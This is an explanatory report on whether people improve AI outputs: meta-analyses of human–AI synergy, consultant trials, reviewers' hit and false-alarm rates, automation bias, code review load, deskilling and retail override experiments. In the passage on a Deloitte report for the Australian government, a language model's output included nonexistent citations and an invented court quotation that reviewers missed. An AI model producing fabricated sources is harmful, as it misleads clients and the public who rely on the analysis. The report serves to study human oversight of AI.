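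The results also depended on the kind of task. About 91% of the effects came from tasks in which people chose between options or gave a number, and in these people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.27. In tasks with an open-ended answer, such as writing a text, the combination did better by 0.19, but with only 34 effects this could be chance. The tasks most like forecasting are those where the answer is a number, such as a house price, and in 24 comparisons of this kind the combination did worse by 0.81.

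### Dividing the task

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave its answer and a person then made the final decision about the same case. Only three experiments instead divided the task between people and AI in advance.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing physical therapy patients | 75% | 87% | 93% |
| Classifying images | 67% | 75% | 84% |
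| Summarising posts (quality out of 7) | 5.8 | 4.7 | 5.5 |

In the therapy experiment, therapists looked at an analysis of the patient and gave the system feedback on particular features, and the system then produced the final assessment. The grocery chain could do the same by having a store manager report the burst pipe and letting the model calculate how far to cut the forecast. In the image experiment, an AI model estimated how likely it and a person each were to classify an image correctly. It classified the images for which its own estimate was higher and passed the rest to the person. In the summarising experiment, people edited drafts written by the AI, and the results were slightly worse than what people wrote from scratch.

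Three experiments are too few to establish a rule. Their four effect sizes average 0.22 for synergy, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a benefit or a loss. The experiments do show that several other arrangements are worth testing as well as the usual one, in which a person reviews a finished answer.

### The 2026 update

Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. In October 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues released an update that covers only experiments with generative AI, using 1,955 effect sizes from 420 peer-reviewed papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53, 0.45 to 0.61). In the 171 effects where the AI was also scored alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (*g* = −0.35, −0.52 to −0.18).

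The two analyses share almost no studies, so the update is close to an independent replication. Experiments with newer and more versatile AI have not continued the rise seen in the earlier data, where average synergy went from −0.56 among studies published in 2020 to 0.11 among those published in 2023. However, the update does not show that synergy has become rarer, because the intervals for −0.23 and −0.35 overlap widely.

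The update also examined which features of the experiments were associated with better results. People gained more from AI when it was stronger than they were. They also gained more when the AI explained its answers, whereas explanations had made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis. When people and AI handled different parts of the task, the combination compared more favourably both with people alone and with whichever was better alone, people or AI. This supports the idea behind the therapy experiment, but the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the others in other ways.

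### How far to trust the averages

Both averages cover widely varying results. In the 2024 analysis, nearly 98% of the variation in synergy reflected real differences between comparisons rather than chance in who took part. Among 315 comparisons on decision tasks scored by accuracy, people and AI together beat the better of the two alone in 140, or 44%. The average is a reason to run a trial before keeping a person in the process to improve accuracy, but it cannot predict the trial's result.

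The evidence for the features that seem to explain the variation is weaker than the evidence for the averages. Vaccaro and colleagues tested each feature separately, without correcting for the number of tests. The link between divided work and synergy has a p-value of 0.031, but testing 20 irrelevant features would produce one p-value below 0.05 on average. Vaccaro and colleagues describe these results as hypotheses to test in new experiments.

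Another problem for the update is that few experiments tested the AI alone. The figure of 0.53 comes from 451 experiments, but the figure of −0.35 comes from only 54. Researchers who test the AI alone may choose different tasks, perhaps ones with clear right answers that the AI is good at. The finding might therefore not hold for the roughly 400 experiments that never tested the AI alone. It does not depend on a few extreme cases, since removing eight experiments with unusual results reduced the shortfall to 0.20, which is still statistically significant.

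Many of the participants were students or crowdworkers (people paid for small online tasks). Professionals might do better, but the evidence is mixed. In the 2024 analysis, average synergy was −0.23 for both experts and non-experts, although the interval for experts (−0.51 to 0.04) just includes zero. In the update, crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did. Studies of crowdworkers may therefore understate how much AI helps professionals, but it isn't clear that they overstate how often professionals fail to improve on the AI.

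The averages also depend on what researchers measured. Most of the 2024 experiments that bear on analytics measured accuracy, but Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person who lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if they prevent rare and very expensive mistakes. A planner who makes some routine forecasts worse but prevents the error with the 900 tubs of yoghurt could save the chain money overall.

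### People who never learned the right answer

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, raise the more specific objection that participants usually had little chance to discover when the AI was reliable. They reviewed the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and recorded what participants could have learned during each experiment. In the typical study, people attended one session, had no practice and worked through about 30 cases without finding out whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants were given the correct answer as they went along.

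The combination did somewhat better in those conditions. Its average against the better of the two was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it. The evidence for a difference was weak, since the data were only 2.4 times as probable if feedback mattered as if it did not. The contrast was larger where the AI also explained its answers:

| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| AI explained its answers | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |
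| All studies | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |

Berger and colleagues take this to mean that explanations help when people can check them against results. Without feedback, an explanation may make a wrong answer more convincing. That could also reconcile the re-analysis with the 2026 update. If explanations lead people to follow a strong AI more often, people will do better than they would alone, even if they catch none of its errors.

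The result is promising, but the evidence for it is narrow. The data on combining feedback with explanations consist of 24 effect sizes from four papers, on tasks such as predicting reoffending and classifying product reviews. No experiment in the set randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. Berger and colleagues call their evidence correlational and ask for experiments that use such random assignment.

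Feedback might also raise people's scores to the AI's level without producing synergy. In three datasets that recorded every answer in order, people learned over time to follow a better-performing AI when the task gave them useful signals about its reliability. Someone who learns that the AI is usually right and always follows it will match its score but never exceed it. To exceed it, she has to learn which cases the AI gets wrong, and if the AI is right 90% of the time, feedback on 30 cases will show her only about three mistakes.

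This objection applies more strongly to some jobs. A demand planner finds out the following week how many tubs were sold, so experiments without feedback probably understate how well an experienced planner could work with a forecast. A loan officer never finds out whether the people she refused would have repaid, so these experiments may describe her situation quite well.

### An analysis run by agents

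The 2026 update is an example of applied analysis in which AI did most of the work. Vaccaro and colleagues chose the question, the rules for including a paper and the main statistical analyses, and registered them before the AI agents began. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol then screened the titles and abstracts of 15,495 papers and passed 2,403. GPT-6 Astra read those, accepted 420 and extracted the means, standard deviations and sample sizes. The system repeats the process on a schedule, so the averages on its website will change as new papers appear.

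The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each step: screening, full reading and extraction. They call this a sanity check and report no error rate from it. They also had a model from another company, Claude Fable 5.1, re-examine 30 papers at each step. Its decisions matched 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions to include a paper after full reading, and it found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes. The disagreements about inclusion arose because the model could not open the full text.

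These checks would catch an agent that was often wrong, but they could easily miss a lower error rate that still mattered. Finding no errors in 30 papers is compatible with errors in almost one paper in ten, or about 40 of the 420. Wrongly rejected papers are harder to find. The screening agent rejected 13,092 papers. If 2% of those were eligible, the analysis would be missing about 260 eligible papers, yet a random check of 30 rejections would have a 55% chance of finding none. Reading 300 rejections would reduce that chance to about 0.2%.

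Some of the agents' decisions also took more judgement than copying a number from a table. For example, the agents had to decide whether an experiment divided the work between people and AI, and the findings about division of labour depend on those decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that models from different companies may make the same mistakes and that larger independent audits are needed. One such audit would be to run the agents on the 74 papers that people coded by hand for the 2024 analysis and compare the results. That would also roughly measure how well AI alone does a meta-analysis.

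### Consultants with GPT-4

Few of the pooled experiments resemble an analyst's ordinary work, so trials with professionals deserve a closer look. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) worked on tasks that senior colleagues had modelled on real assignments. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in writing prompts. The consultants' performance affected their standing at the firm, so they had reason to try. The article appeared in March 2026, but the consultants used the version of GPT-4 available in April 2023.

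About half of them developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 short tasks, such as dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. Graders scored the answers out of 10, and consultants averaged 4.4 without AI, 5.7 with GPT-4, and 5.9 with GPT-4 and training. The gain from GPT-4 without training is *g* = 2.4, several times the average in either meta-analysis. One reason is that averaging 18 answers for each person leaves little spread between people, so the same gain in points gives a larger *g*. Consultants with AI also finished more of the tasks and worked faster.

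The other 373 consultants had to tell a chief executive which of a company's brands had the most potential to grow. They received notes from interviews with company insiders and a spreadsheet of financial data. The spreadsheet looked complete, but interpreting it correctly required details from the interviews.

| | Right brand | Average time | Quality of argument (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
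| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and training | 60.0% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

Consultants with AI were wrong more often than those without it, and those who had received training did worst, although the difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Dell'Acqua and colleagues attribute the errors to relying too much on GPT-4, and the shorter times fit that explanation. The last column is perhaps more worrying, because graders who did not know the right answer rated the recommendations written with AI as clearer and more persuasive, even among consultants who had picked the wrong brand. An executive who judged the analysis by its presentation would have trusted the less accurate groups more.

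The one-fifth figure does not apply to business analyses in general, because BCG and the researchers built the task around a weakness of GPT-4 and checked beforehand that just pasting in the instructions would not solve it. A current model might notice the interview details. The trial does show that professionals working in their own field can fail to recognise a task on which the AI is misleading them.

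Neither half of the trial had an AI-alone group, so the trial did not measure what the consultants added to GPT-4. On the shoe tasks, GPT-4 alone might have scored 5.7, which would mean the consultants added nothing, or it might have scored 3. If GPT-4 alone had always chosen wrongly on the brand task, as the designers more or less intended, the consultants would have added 60 to 71 percentage points to its accuracy, even though their own accuracy was 14 to 25 points lower with the AI than without it.

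### Consultants doing data science

Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, asked whether AI could stand in for expertise that people lack. In spring 2024, they randomly assigned BCG consultants to two groups. One group got ChatGPT, running GPT-4, and training in how to use it. The other got training in resources such as Google and the programming website Stack Overflow. Each consultant then had 90 minutes for each of two data-science tasks, out of a possible three. One task was to clean and query two datasets in Python, another tested statistical understanding, and the third was to build a model to predict football results. More than 60% of the consultants had never coded or knew only the basics. For comparison, 44 of BCG's data scientists did the tasks without AI. The table shows how far the consultants' average scores fell below the data scientists' average.

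| Task | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 63 points | 14 points |
| Statistics | 32 points | 12 points |
| Prediction | 43 points | 26 points |

ChatGPT closed most of the gap in coding and statistics, but less than half of it in prediction, where consultants had to decide what kind of model to use and how much to trust it. The coding score slightly overstates how well they did, because it counts the share of steps done correctly. Only five of the roughly 167 consultants with ChatGPT got the whole coding task right, and none of those without it did.

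Previous knowledge still seemed to help. Consultants who were already comfortable with coding and used ChatGPT came within 5 points of the data scientists on coding and statistics, but remained 20 points behind on prediction. The consultants did not appear to learn the skills themselves. When they later answered technical questions without ChatGPT, those who had used it did no better than the others. The ChatGPT users were also worse at predicting which problems it could solve, which they would need to know to decide when to check its work.

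The researchers randomised 986 consultants, but only 487 completed both tasks. Similar numbers dropped out of each group, so dropout probably did not create the difference between the groups. However, those who stayed may have been unusually keen. The paper's co-authors included BCG and OpenAI employees, and Wiles was a paid consultant to BCG at the time.

ChatGPT by itself would get the final answers to the tasks wrong, but it might have earned much of the partial credit for coding. Wiles and colleagues also had no group of data scientists using ChatGPT. Their trial compares novices with AI to experts without it, which is useful to a firm that cannot hire enough data scientists. A firm deciding whether to keep its data scientists would need to know how much better they are than novices when both have AI.

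### Data analysts and newer models

Both BCG trials used GPT-4, which newer models have since overtaken. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) tested how progress in models affects professional work. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers completed tasks from their fields using one of 13 language models. Each year of model progress reduced task time by 8%, which would compound to about 22% over three years. Merali attributes 56% of the gain to greater computing power in training and 44% to better algorithms.

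The gains were much larger on analytical tasks that people could do by consulting the model than on agentic tasks, in which the model had to use other tools. That difference may have narrowed, since agents improved so much in 2026. The 8% measures how quickly people finished. If a newer model did more of a task by itself, people would finish sooner even if they added less to the result.

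## Whether reviewers catch AI errors

When people with AI score lower than the AI alone, the joint score does not show whether they missed its errors or wrongly changed its correct answers. Researchers can separate the two by treating review as a detection task. The *hit rate*, H, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects. The *false-alarm rate*, F, is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes.

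Suppose an AI produces 1,000 forecasts, of which 50 are wrong. A planner catches 60% of the errors and wrongly changes 5% of the sound forecasts. On average, she corrects 30 errors but changes 47.5 of the 950 sound ones. If all those changes do harm, 67.5 forecasts are now wrong instead of 50. The real damage may be smaller, since some changes are too small to matter much, such as raising a forecast from 100 tubs of yoghurt to 102.

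The balance gets worse as errors become rarer:

| Errors per 1,000 before review | Errors removed | Errors added, at most | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 120 | 40 | 120 |
| 100 | 60 | 45 | 85 |
| 50 | 30 | 47.5 | 67.5 |
| 10 | 6 | 49.5 | 53.5 |

If e is the share of outputs that are wrong and every false alarm adds an error, review reduces the number of errors only when

e > F / (H + F)

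For this planner, the threshold is a model error rate of 7.7%. If a new model cuts the error rate from 10% to 5%, she goes from improving the forecasts to making them worse, although her own work hasn't changed. To break even at an error rate of 5%, the errors she catches would have to be about 1.6 times as harmful, on average, as the errors she adds. At 1%, they would have to be more than 8 times as harmful.

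Telling her to be more vigilant may not help, because suspicious reviewers tend to change more of everything. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, separates a reviewer's suspicion from the ability to tell good outputs from bad ones, which it measures as

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. The planner's d′ is about 1.9. In the simplest version of the theory, she could have the same ability but be suspicious enough to catch 85% of errors and change 20% of sound forecasts, which would leave about 197 errors. If she acted only when nearly certain, she could catch 33% of errors and change 1% of sound forecasts, which would leave about 43 errors, fewer than if nobody had reviewed the forecasts.

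### Doctors and a failing AI

A hit rate of 60% is not unusually low. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites earlier research in which experienced doctors reading mammograms failed to overrule wrong computer advice in 33% to 48% of cases. Automation bias, a common explanation for such results, can also lead people not to look for a problem because the system raised no alarm.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors would notice an AI malfunctioning. Their 48 participants, 18 of whom were final-year medical students, each classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They learned beforehand that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but the researchers had edited its recommendations so that it was right in nine of the first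 ten cases, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as a further clue to the malfunction.

The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so 58% is also their hit rate there, the share of the AI's errors they rejected. In the first block the AI gave only one wrong answer, so 81% accuracy implies a false-alarm rate of roughly 10% to 21%, the share of the AI's correct answers they rejected. The exact figure depends on how often they caught the one error. They were less accurate than the AI in the first block, and less accurate than participants working without the AI in the other three.

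After the experiment, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

Half the participants had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, a common proposal for preventing automation bias. Answering first did not improve their accuracy overall. In the last block they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group, that gap could be due to chance, so it is safer to conclude only that answering first did not help.

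These participants' unaided answers stayed about as accurate throughout, but they lost confidence in those answers faster than they lost trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% led them to doubt themselves instead of the AI. In the medical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed, doctors who answered first instead kept their wrong answers. Answering first evidently doesn't guarantee that people will give the AI's advice the right weight.

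The trial tested one narrow skill in a laboratory, where participants did not have the patient's other records. The AI also failed faster and more completely than most real systems would. A slower decline might be even harder to notice, though doctors in a clinic would have other evidence to check the AI's output against.

### The same mark from a colleague or an AI

Reviewers may also leave an error in place when the evidence against it is in front of them. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to check the mark on one piece of student work. The mark was always 5 out of 10, but the fair mark was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. Teachers could work this out from a checklist showing which of the five answers were correct. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that either a colleague or an AI had given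 the 5.

The table shows the average gap between the teacher's final mark and the fair one. Leaving the 5 unchanged would produce a gap of 3.

| Fair mark | "A colleague gave the 5" | "An AI gave the 5" |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (the 5 is too harsh) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| 2 (the 5 is too generous) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers corrected the harsh mark less when they thought it came from an AI. The gap was 14% larger before adjusting for differences between the teachers. After adjustment, Goulas and colleagues estimated that it was 0.30 points, or 22%, larger (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50 points). For the generous mark, the AI label made no significant difference.

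The label explains only a small part of the failure. Teachers left a gap of 1.38 points even when they believed a colleague had been too harsh. Much of what looks like deference to AI may therefore be reluctance to move far from any existing mark.

Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the label's effect to teachers seeing the harsh AI as competent. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both versions. Teachers also answered the competence questions after choosing a mark, so some may have been justifying their decision.

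Being comfortable with technology did not seem to protect teachers. The effect on harsh marks was clear among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or rated themselves highly on technology, and close to zero among the others. But the estimates for some of these groups overlap, so the differences between them are uncertain.

### Checking an AI's analysis

Reviewing a report is harder than reviewing a mark, because the errors can be anywhere. In 2025 the Australian government published a report on a computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. It had commissioned the report from Deloitte Australia for about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, found that the report cited works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. One of these works was a book attributed to a law professor at his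 university, on a subject outside her field. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of a language model, and refunded part of its fee.

Neither the firm nor the department caught these errors before publication, although a library search would have exposed the false references. Rudge had the advantage of knowing the field well enough to find the book implausible. The department said the corrections did not affect the report's recommendations. That may be true, but it doesn't show that anyone checked the analysis more carefully than the references. A public failure like this also provides no estimate of the hit rate, since nobody hears about the reports in which reviewers caught everything.

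Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested people who rely on such analyses at work. They gave ten marketing and sales professionals, none of them programmers, eight analyses of a television maker's sales, produced by the language model Llama 3.1, with plain-English explanations of the methods. They encouraged participants to be critical by warning them on each task that the AI often made mistakes, telling them to list its shortcomings, and offering a bonus to the three who did best.

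The ten reviewers did not catch any flaw consistently, and some serious flaws were missed by all ten. When the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200, it tested only $1,000, and five reviewers noticed. Most missed that its explanation of sudden sales peaks ignored holidays, which any marketer knows about. When it looked for the best advertising spend, it considered only amounts the company had tried before, and nobody objected. Reviewers were better at spotting errors in what the AI wrote than at noticing what it had left out. They also raised some false alarms. For example, one wanted to use more of the data for testing the model than for training it.

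The sample is tiny and the model is old, so the study is weak evidence of how often a current model would make these mistakes. But it suggests that expertise in a field isn't enough if people don't apply it when they read about statistical methods. Virk and Liu also found that years of experience did not explain who assessed the AI's choices well.

In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 90 people whose work involves data analysis to rate ten claims each about visitors to a shopping website, on a scale from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). Four of the ten claims were wrong. One group saw only the claims. Another also saw the code and its output, and a third saw the steps of the analysis in plain language, with any inconsistency highlighted in red.

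| What participants saw | Average rating of correct claims | Average rating of wrong claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claims only | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| Code and output | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| Steps, with errors in red | 2.79 | −2.17 |

People who saw only the claims rated the wrong ones slightly higher than the correct ones. Seeing the code helped, but people who saw it were still undecided, on average, about the wrong claims, perhaps because more than half of them were beginners at coding or had never coded.

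Comparing a claim with the output would also have missed some of the errors. In one, the AI reported that email brought in 45% of visitors aged 45 to 70. The claim matched the output, but the code didn't select that age group, so the figure was for all visitors. A reviewer had to notice the missing step, much as Virk and Liu's participants had to notice the missing holidays.

The red highlighting looks extremely effective in an experiment where the researchers had planted the errors and so knew what to highlight. This shows that people believe a correct warning, but not that they would reject a false warning or find an error by reading the steps with no warning at all. Some of the researchers work for Adaptive Machines, and the team was testing its own technique.

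### Twice the work for each reviewer

All these participants could concentrate on a few cases, but at work AI can also increase the number of cases that need review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes each engineer completed, and the engineers roughly reached it after ten months. By then there were 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review.

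| Share of code changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This suggests that reviewers had no more time to review closely than before, though they may have read some changes carefully and approved them without comment.

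Despite this, the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues reasonably interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it is much weaker evidence that review still worked. Suppose that 5% of changes used to contain an error and reviewers caught 60% of them, so that 2% of changes went out with an error. If AI cut the error rate to 3% and reviewers now caught only a third of the errors, 2% of changes would still go out with an error, even though review had become less effective.

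Reversals also happen only after someone notices a problem, so counting them can miss slow damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain. Even if the share of changes reversed stays flat, three times as many changes means three times as many reversals. Errors in analytics may be even harder to notice, because a faulty program often crashes, while a forecast that is 10% too high may only cause a little more waste each week.

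*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in code from 224 organisations. People reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap. He and colleagues found that AI-written changes were about as likely to get a human review as other changes by the same author in the same month. In both studies, the volume of work seems to matter more than whether AI wrote a particular change.

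### Loss of skill

Reviewers may also become less able to find errors if they stop doing the work themselves. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI to point out suspicious growths. They compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

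This was an observational study of 19 experienced doctors, with no comparison group who never used the AI. Something else may have changed between the two periods, such as the doctors' workload or the patients' health, although adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the difference. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have fallen out of the habit of searching carefully, which might be easier to reverse. A stronger replication would randomly assign some doctors to start using the AI later and test everyone without it at regular intervals.

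A planner who reviews forecasts could do the equivalent by making some forecasts unaided every month and comparing her errors over time. This would take little effort, and it would also show how accurate people are without AI, which most organisations don't measure.

### Remedies for weak review

Requiring reviewers to answer first did not make them better at overruling the AI in the heart-sound trial, but Schlicker and colleagues suggest that it could preserve skill. It also creates a record of how often people and the AI disagree. If doctors alone are right 75% of the time and their errors are independent of the AI's, they will disagree with the AI in 30% of cases when it is right 90% of the time, and in 75% when it is always wrong. A single doctor might blame herself for the change, but a hospital that combined the answers of 24 doctors would see disagreements rise from about 72 to 180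 in every 240 cases. The hospital would know that something had changed, but not whether the doctors or the AI had got worse.

Some evidence suggests that clearer explanations help reviewers catch errors, at least simple ones. In a second survey with 18 new participants, Virk and Liu set out the AI's methods as separate steps. Eight of the nine people who saw this version of the pricing analysis noticed that the AI had tested only one price. When each step also listed two alternatives, only four of nine noticed, perhaps because the technical detail distracted them. The alternatives seemed to help on some other tasks. With nine people per version, these differences are only suggestive.

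Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, proposes adding known errors to the work and measuring the share that reviewers catch. This is an opinion piece with no data, but the method measures that hit rate directly, which few organisations can do otherwise. A precise estimate requires a fair number of planted errors. If a reviewer catches 30 of 50, the true hit rate could plausibly be from about 46% to 74%, and with 120 of 200 the range narrows to about 53% to 67%. The organisation also needs to count how many sound outputs the reviewer changes, or it will reward people who change everything. The planted errors should resemble real ones, including missing steps, because obvious typing mistakes would make reviewers look better than they are.

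Planted errors also let an organisation give reviewers immediate feedback on what they missed. Berger and colleagues' re-analysis suggests that feedback may help, but the evidence is only correlational. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes a classroom system that puts small, realistic bugs into AI-written code and gives students feedback as they look for them. The paper covers 2,636 student sessions, so the approach is practical on a fairly large scale, at least for teaching. A company would have to remove every planted error before anyone acted on the work.

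Reviewing fewer cases could help more than any of these, if the organisation can choose them well. Suppose a warning system flags 100 of the 1,000 forecasts, including 30 of the 50 errors, and the planner reviews only those. If she still catches 60% of errors and changes 5% of sound forecasts, she would remove 18 errors and add at most 3.5. That would leave 35.5 errors, compared with 67.5 if she reviewed everything, and take a tenth of the work. If she used some of the time saved to look more closely and caught 80%, 29.5 would remain.

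These figures depend on the warning system. If it picked 100 forecasts at random, she would remove 3 errors and might add 4.75. Even the good system leaves 20 errors unflagged. Someone therefore also needs to check a random sample of the unflagged forecasts, so that the company can estimate how many errors the system misses.

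## What happens when experts overrule models at work

A company can plant errors to measure how often a reviewer catches them, but this doesn't show whether her ordinary overrides improve decisions. An expert overrides a model by replacing its output with a different decision or number. The benefit is hard to measure because the company usually learns the result of only one of the two choices. If a manager keeps a product that the model recommended dropping, the accounts show what the product earned, but not what the shelf space would have earned without it.

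Comparing overridden cases with the rest doesn't show whether the overrides helped, because experts choose which cases to overrule. If they step in mainly on difficult products, those products will do worse than the others even if every override was wise.

A company can measure what overrides add by letting experts propose them as usual and then carrying out a random selection. The blocked overrides show what the model achieves on the same kind of case. Suppose planners propose 1,000 overrides and the company carries out 500, chosen at random. If the products earn an average of £52 where the company followed the planner and £50 where it followed the model, an override is worth about £2. Random selection spreads the difficult products evenly between the two groups, so they can't explain the difference.

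The planners should not know which overrides the company will block, because they might take less care over those. The company should also keep close substitutes in the same group. If it blocked a discount on one black T-shirt and allowed it on a similar one, customers would switch to the cheaper shirt and the comparison would exaggerate the effect of the discount.

### Three sets of trials in retail

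*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports a trial at an American car parts retailer. The retailer's algorithm forecast demand from local car registrations, the weather and past sales, and picked out weak products for removal from stores. The company's merchants, who decide what to stock, rejected more than half of its choices and kept the products. For 12 months, the retailer followed these overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* The trial covered more than 30,000 products.

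The overrides reduced profit by 5.77% overall, but they raised it by more than 23% for new products whose sales were still growing. The overall result was negative because most of the products were mature or in decline.

The merchants seem to have had private information about the new products. While a car is under warranty, dealers do the repairs and buy parts directly from the manufacturers. So before an independent retailer has any sales to analyse, the manufacturers learn which parts of a new model wear out. Merchants told the researchers that they often talked to suppliers about this. The explanation is convincing, but it comes from interviews and the trial did not test it separately.

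In a later trial at a spare-parts chain, merchants adjusted forecasts instead of making the final decision. An inventory algorithm then decided what to stock, using the adjusted forecasts for one group of products and the original forecasts for another. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) report in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* that the adjustments raised profit by 4.92% on average.

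Nearly all of that gain came from a small share of the 17,476 products. When Kesavan and colleagues ranked the products by their gross margin in the previous year, the top tenth accounted for 66% of the gain and the top fifth for 97%. Among products with below-average margins, adjustments mostly made no difference or reduced profit. Yet the merchants adjusted 79% of established low-margin products, almost the same share as for established high-margin ones (82%). By these estimates, if they had adjusted only the 30% of products with the highest margins, the company would have gained about 7% more than it did, for less than a third of the work. The researchers used the same data to find this pattern and to estimate the benefit of acting on it, so a company that tried this approach might gain less.

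The third case is Zalando, a European online fashion retailer. Every week, its algorithm sets a separate discount for each product in each country. Category managers can override the algorithm, but only to lower the price, and their discount applies in every country. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments in which the company blocked these overrides for randomly chosen clusters of products. The managers did not know that the first experiment was happening.

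The first experiment lasted 15 days and covered about 32,000 products in 12 countries. To limit the commercial risk, Zalando included only the half of overrides that looked least promising, based on how the predicted profit margin at the manager's price compared with the margin at the algorithm's price. Blocking these overrides raised prices by about 30% and reduced sales by 65% and revenue by 60%, but increased profit by 237%. The percentage increase in profit was so large partly because profit was low to begin with. In one half of the sample, the products were making a loss at the managers' prices.

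The second experiment lasted 13 days and covered about 650,000 products in eight countries. Managers had overridden about 7% of the prices, and the experiment included overrides of every predicted quality. Blocking them reduced revenue from the affected products by 38% and had no clear effect on profit. Profit fell when Zalando blocked the half with the better predicted margins and appeared to rise when it blocked the other half, though that increase could have been due to chance. The other half contained the same kind of override as the first experiment, so the two results point in the same direction, but the second doesn't confirm the size of the first.

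### Why the results differ

| Trial | What experts could do | Effect of overrides on profit | Where overrides did best | Where overrides did worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kesavan and Kushwaha | Keep products the algorithm would drop | −5.77% | New products | Mature and declining products |
| Kesavan and colleagues | Change a forecast that the algorithm then used | +4.92% | New products and those with high margins | Some products with low margins |
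| Huelden and colleagues, first experiment | Lower prices (least promising half of overrides) | Large reduction | Overrides nearest the middle of the ranking | Overrides at the bottom of the ranking |
| Huelden and colleagues, second experiment | Lower prices (all overrides) | No clear effect | Overrides with good predicted margins | Overrides with poor predicted margins |

The effects differed in sign partly because the experts were overruling different decisions. In the 2020 trial, the algorithm picked out products that were selling badly, and merchants could only intervene to keep them. A merchant who was generally reluctant to drop products would therefore make many bad overrides. In the 2025 trial, merchants used what they knew about demand to raise or lower a forecast, and the algorithm still calculated how much stock the forecast justified. George Mason University's article had suggested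 a similar division of work after the first trial, with buyers choosing the products and the algorithm allocating them to stores.

Zalando's managers couldn't set a separate price for each product in each country, because a category contains about 39,000 products on average. A discount that suits Germany may be needlessly deep in Italy. Some of the loss in the first experiment may therefore be due to coarse pricing rather than poor knowledge of fashion.

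Some of the managers' successes may not depend on knowledge of fashion either. Zalando's algorithm works within safety limits, such as a maximum weekly price change, and managers can exceed them. Huelden and colleagues think the best overrides are those where a manager wants a big change and the algorithm's own predictions suggest it would be profitable. If so, the company might get part of the benefit by relaxing the limits when the algorithm's predictions are reliable. Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando, which gave them unusually good access to its pricing but also a stake in its methods.

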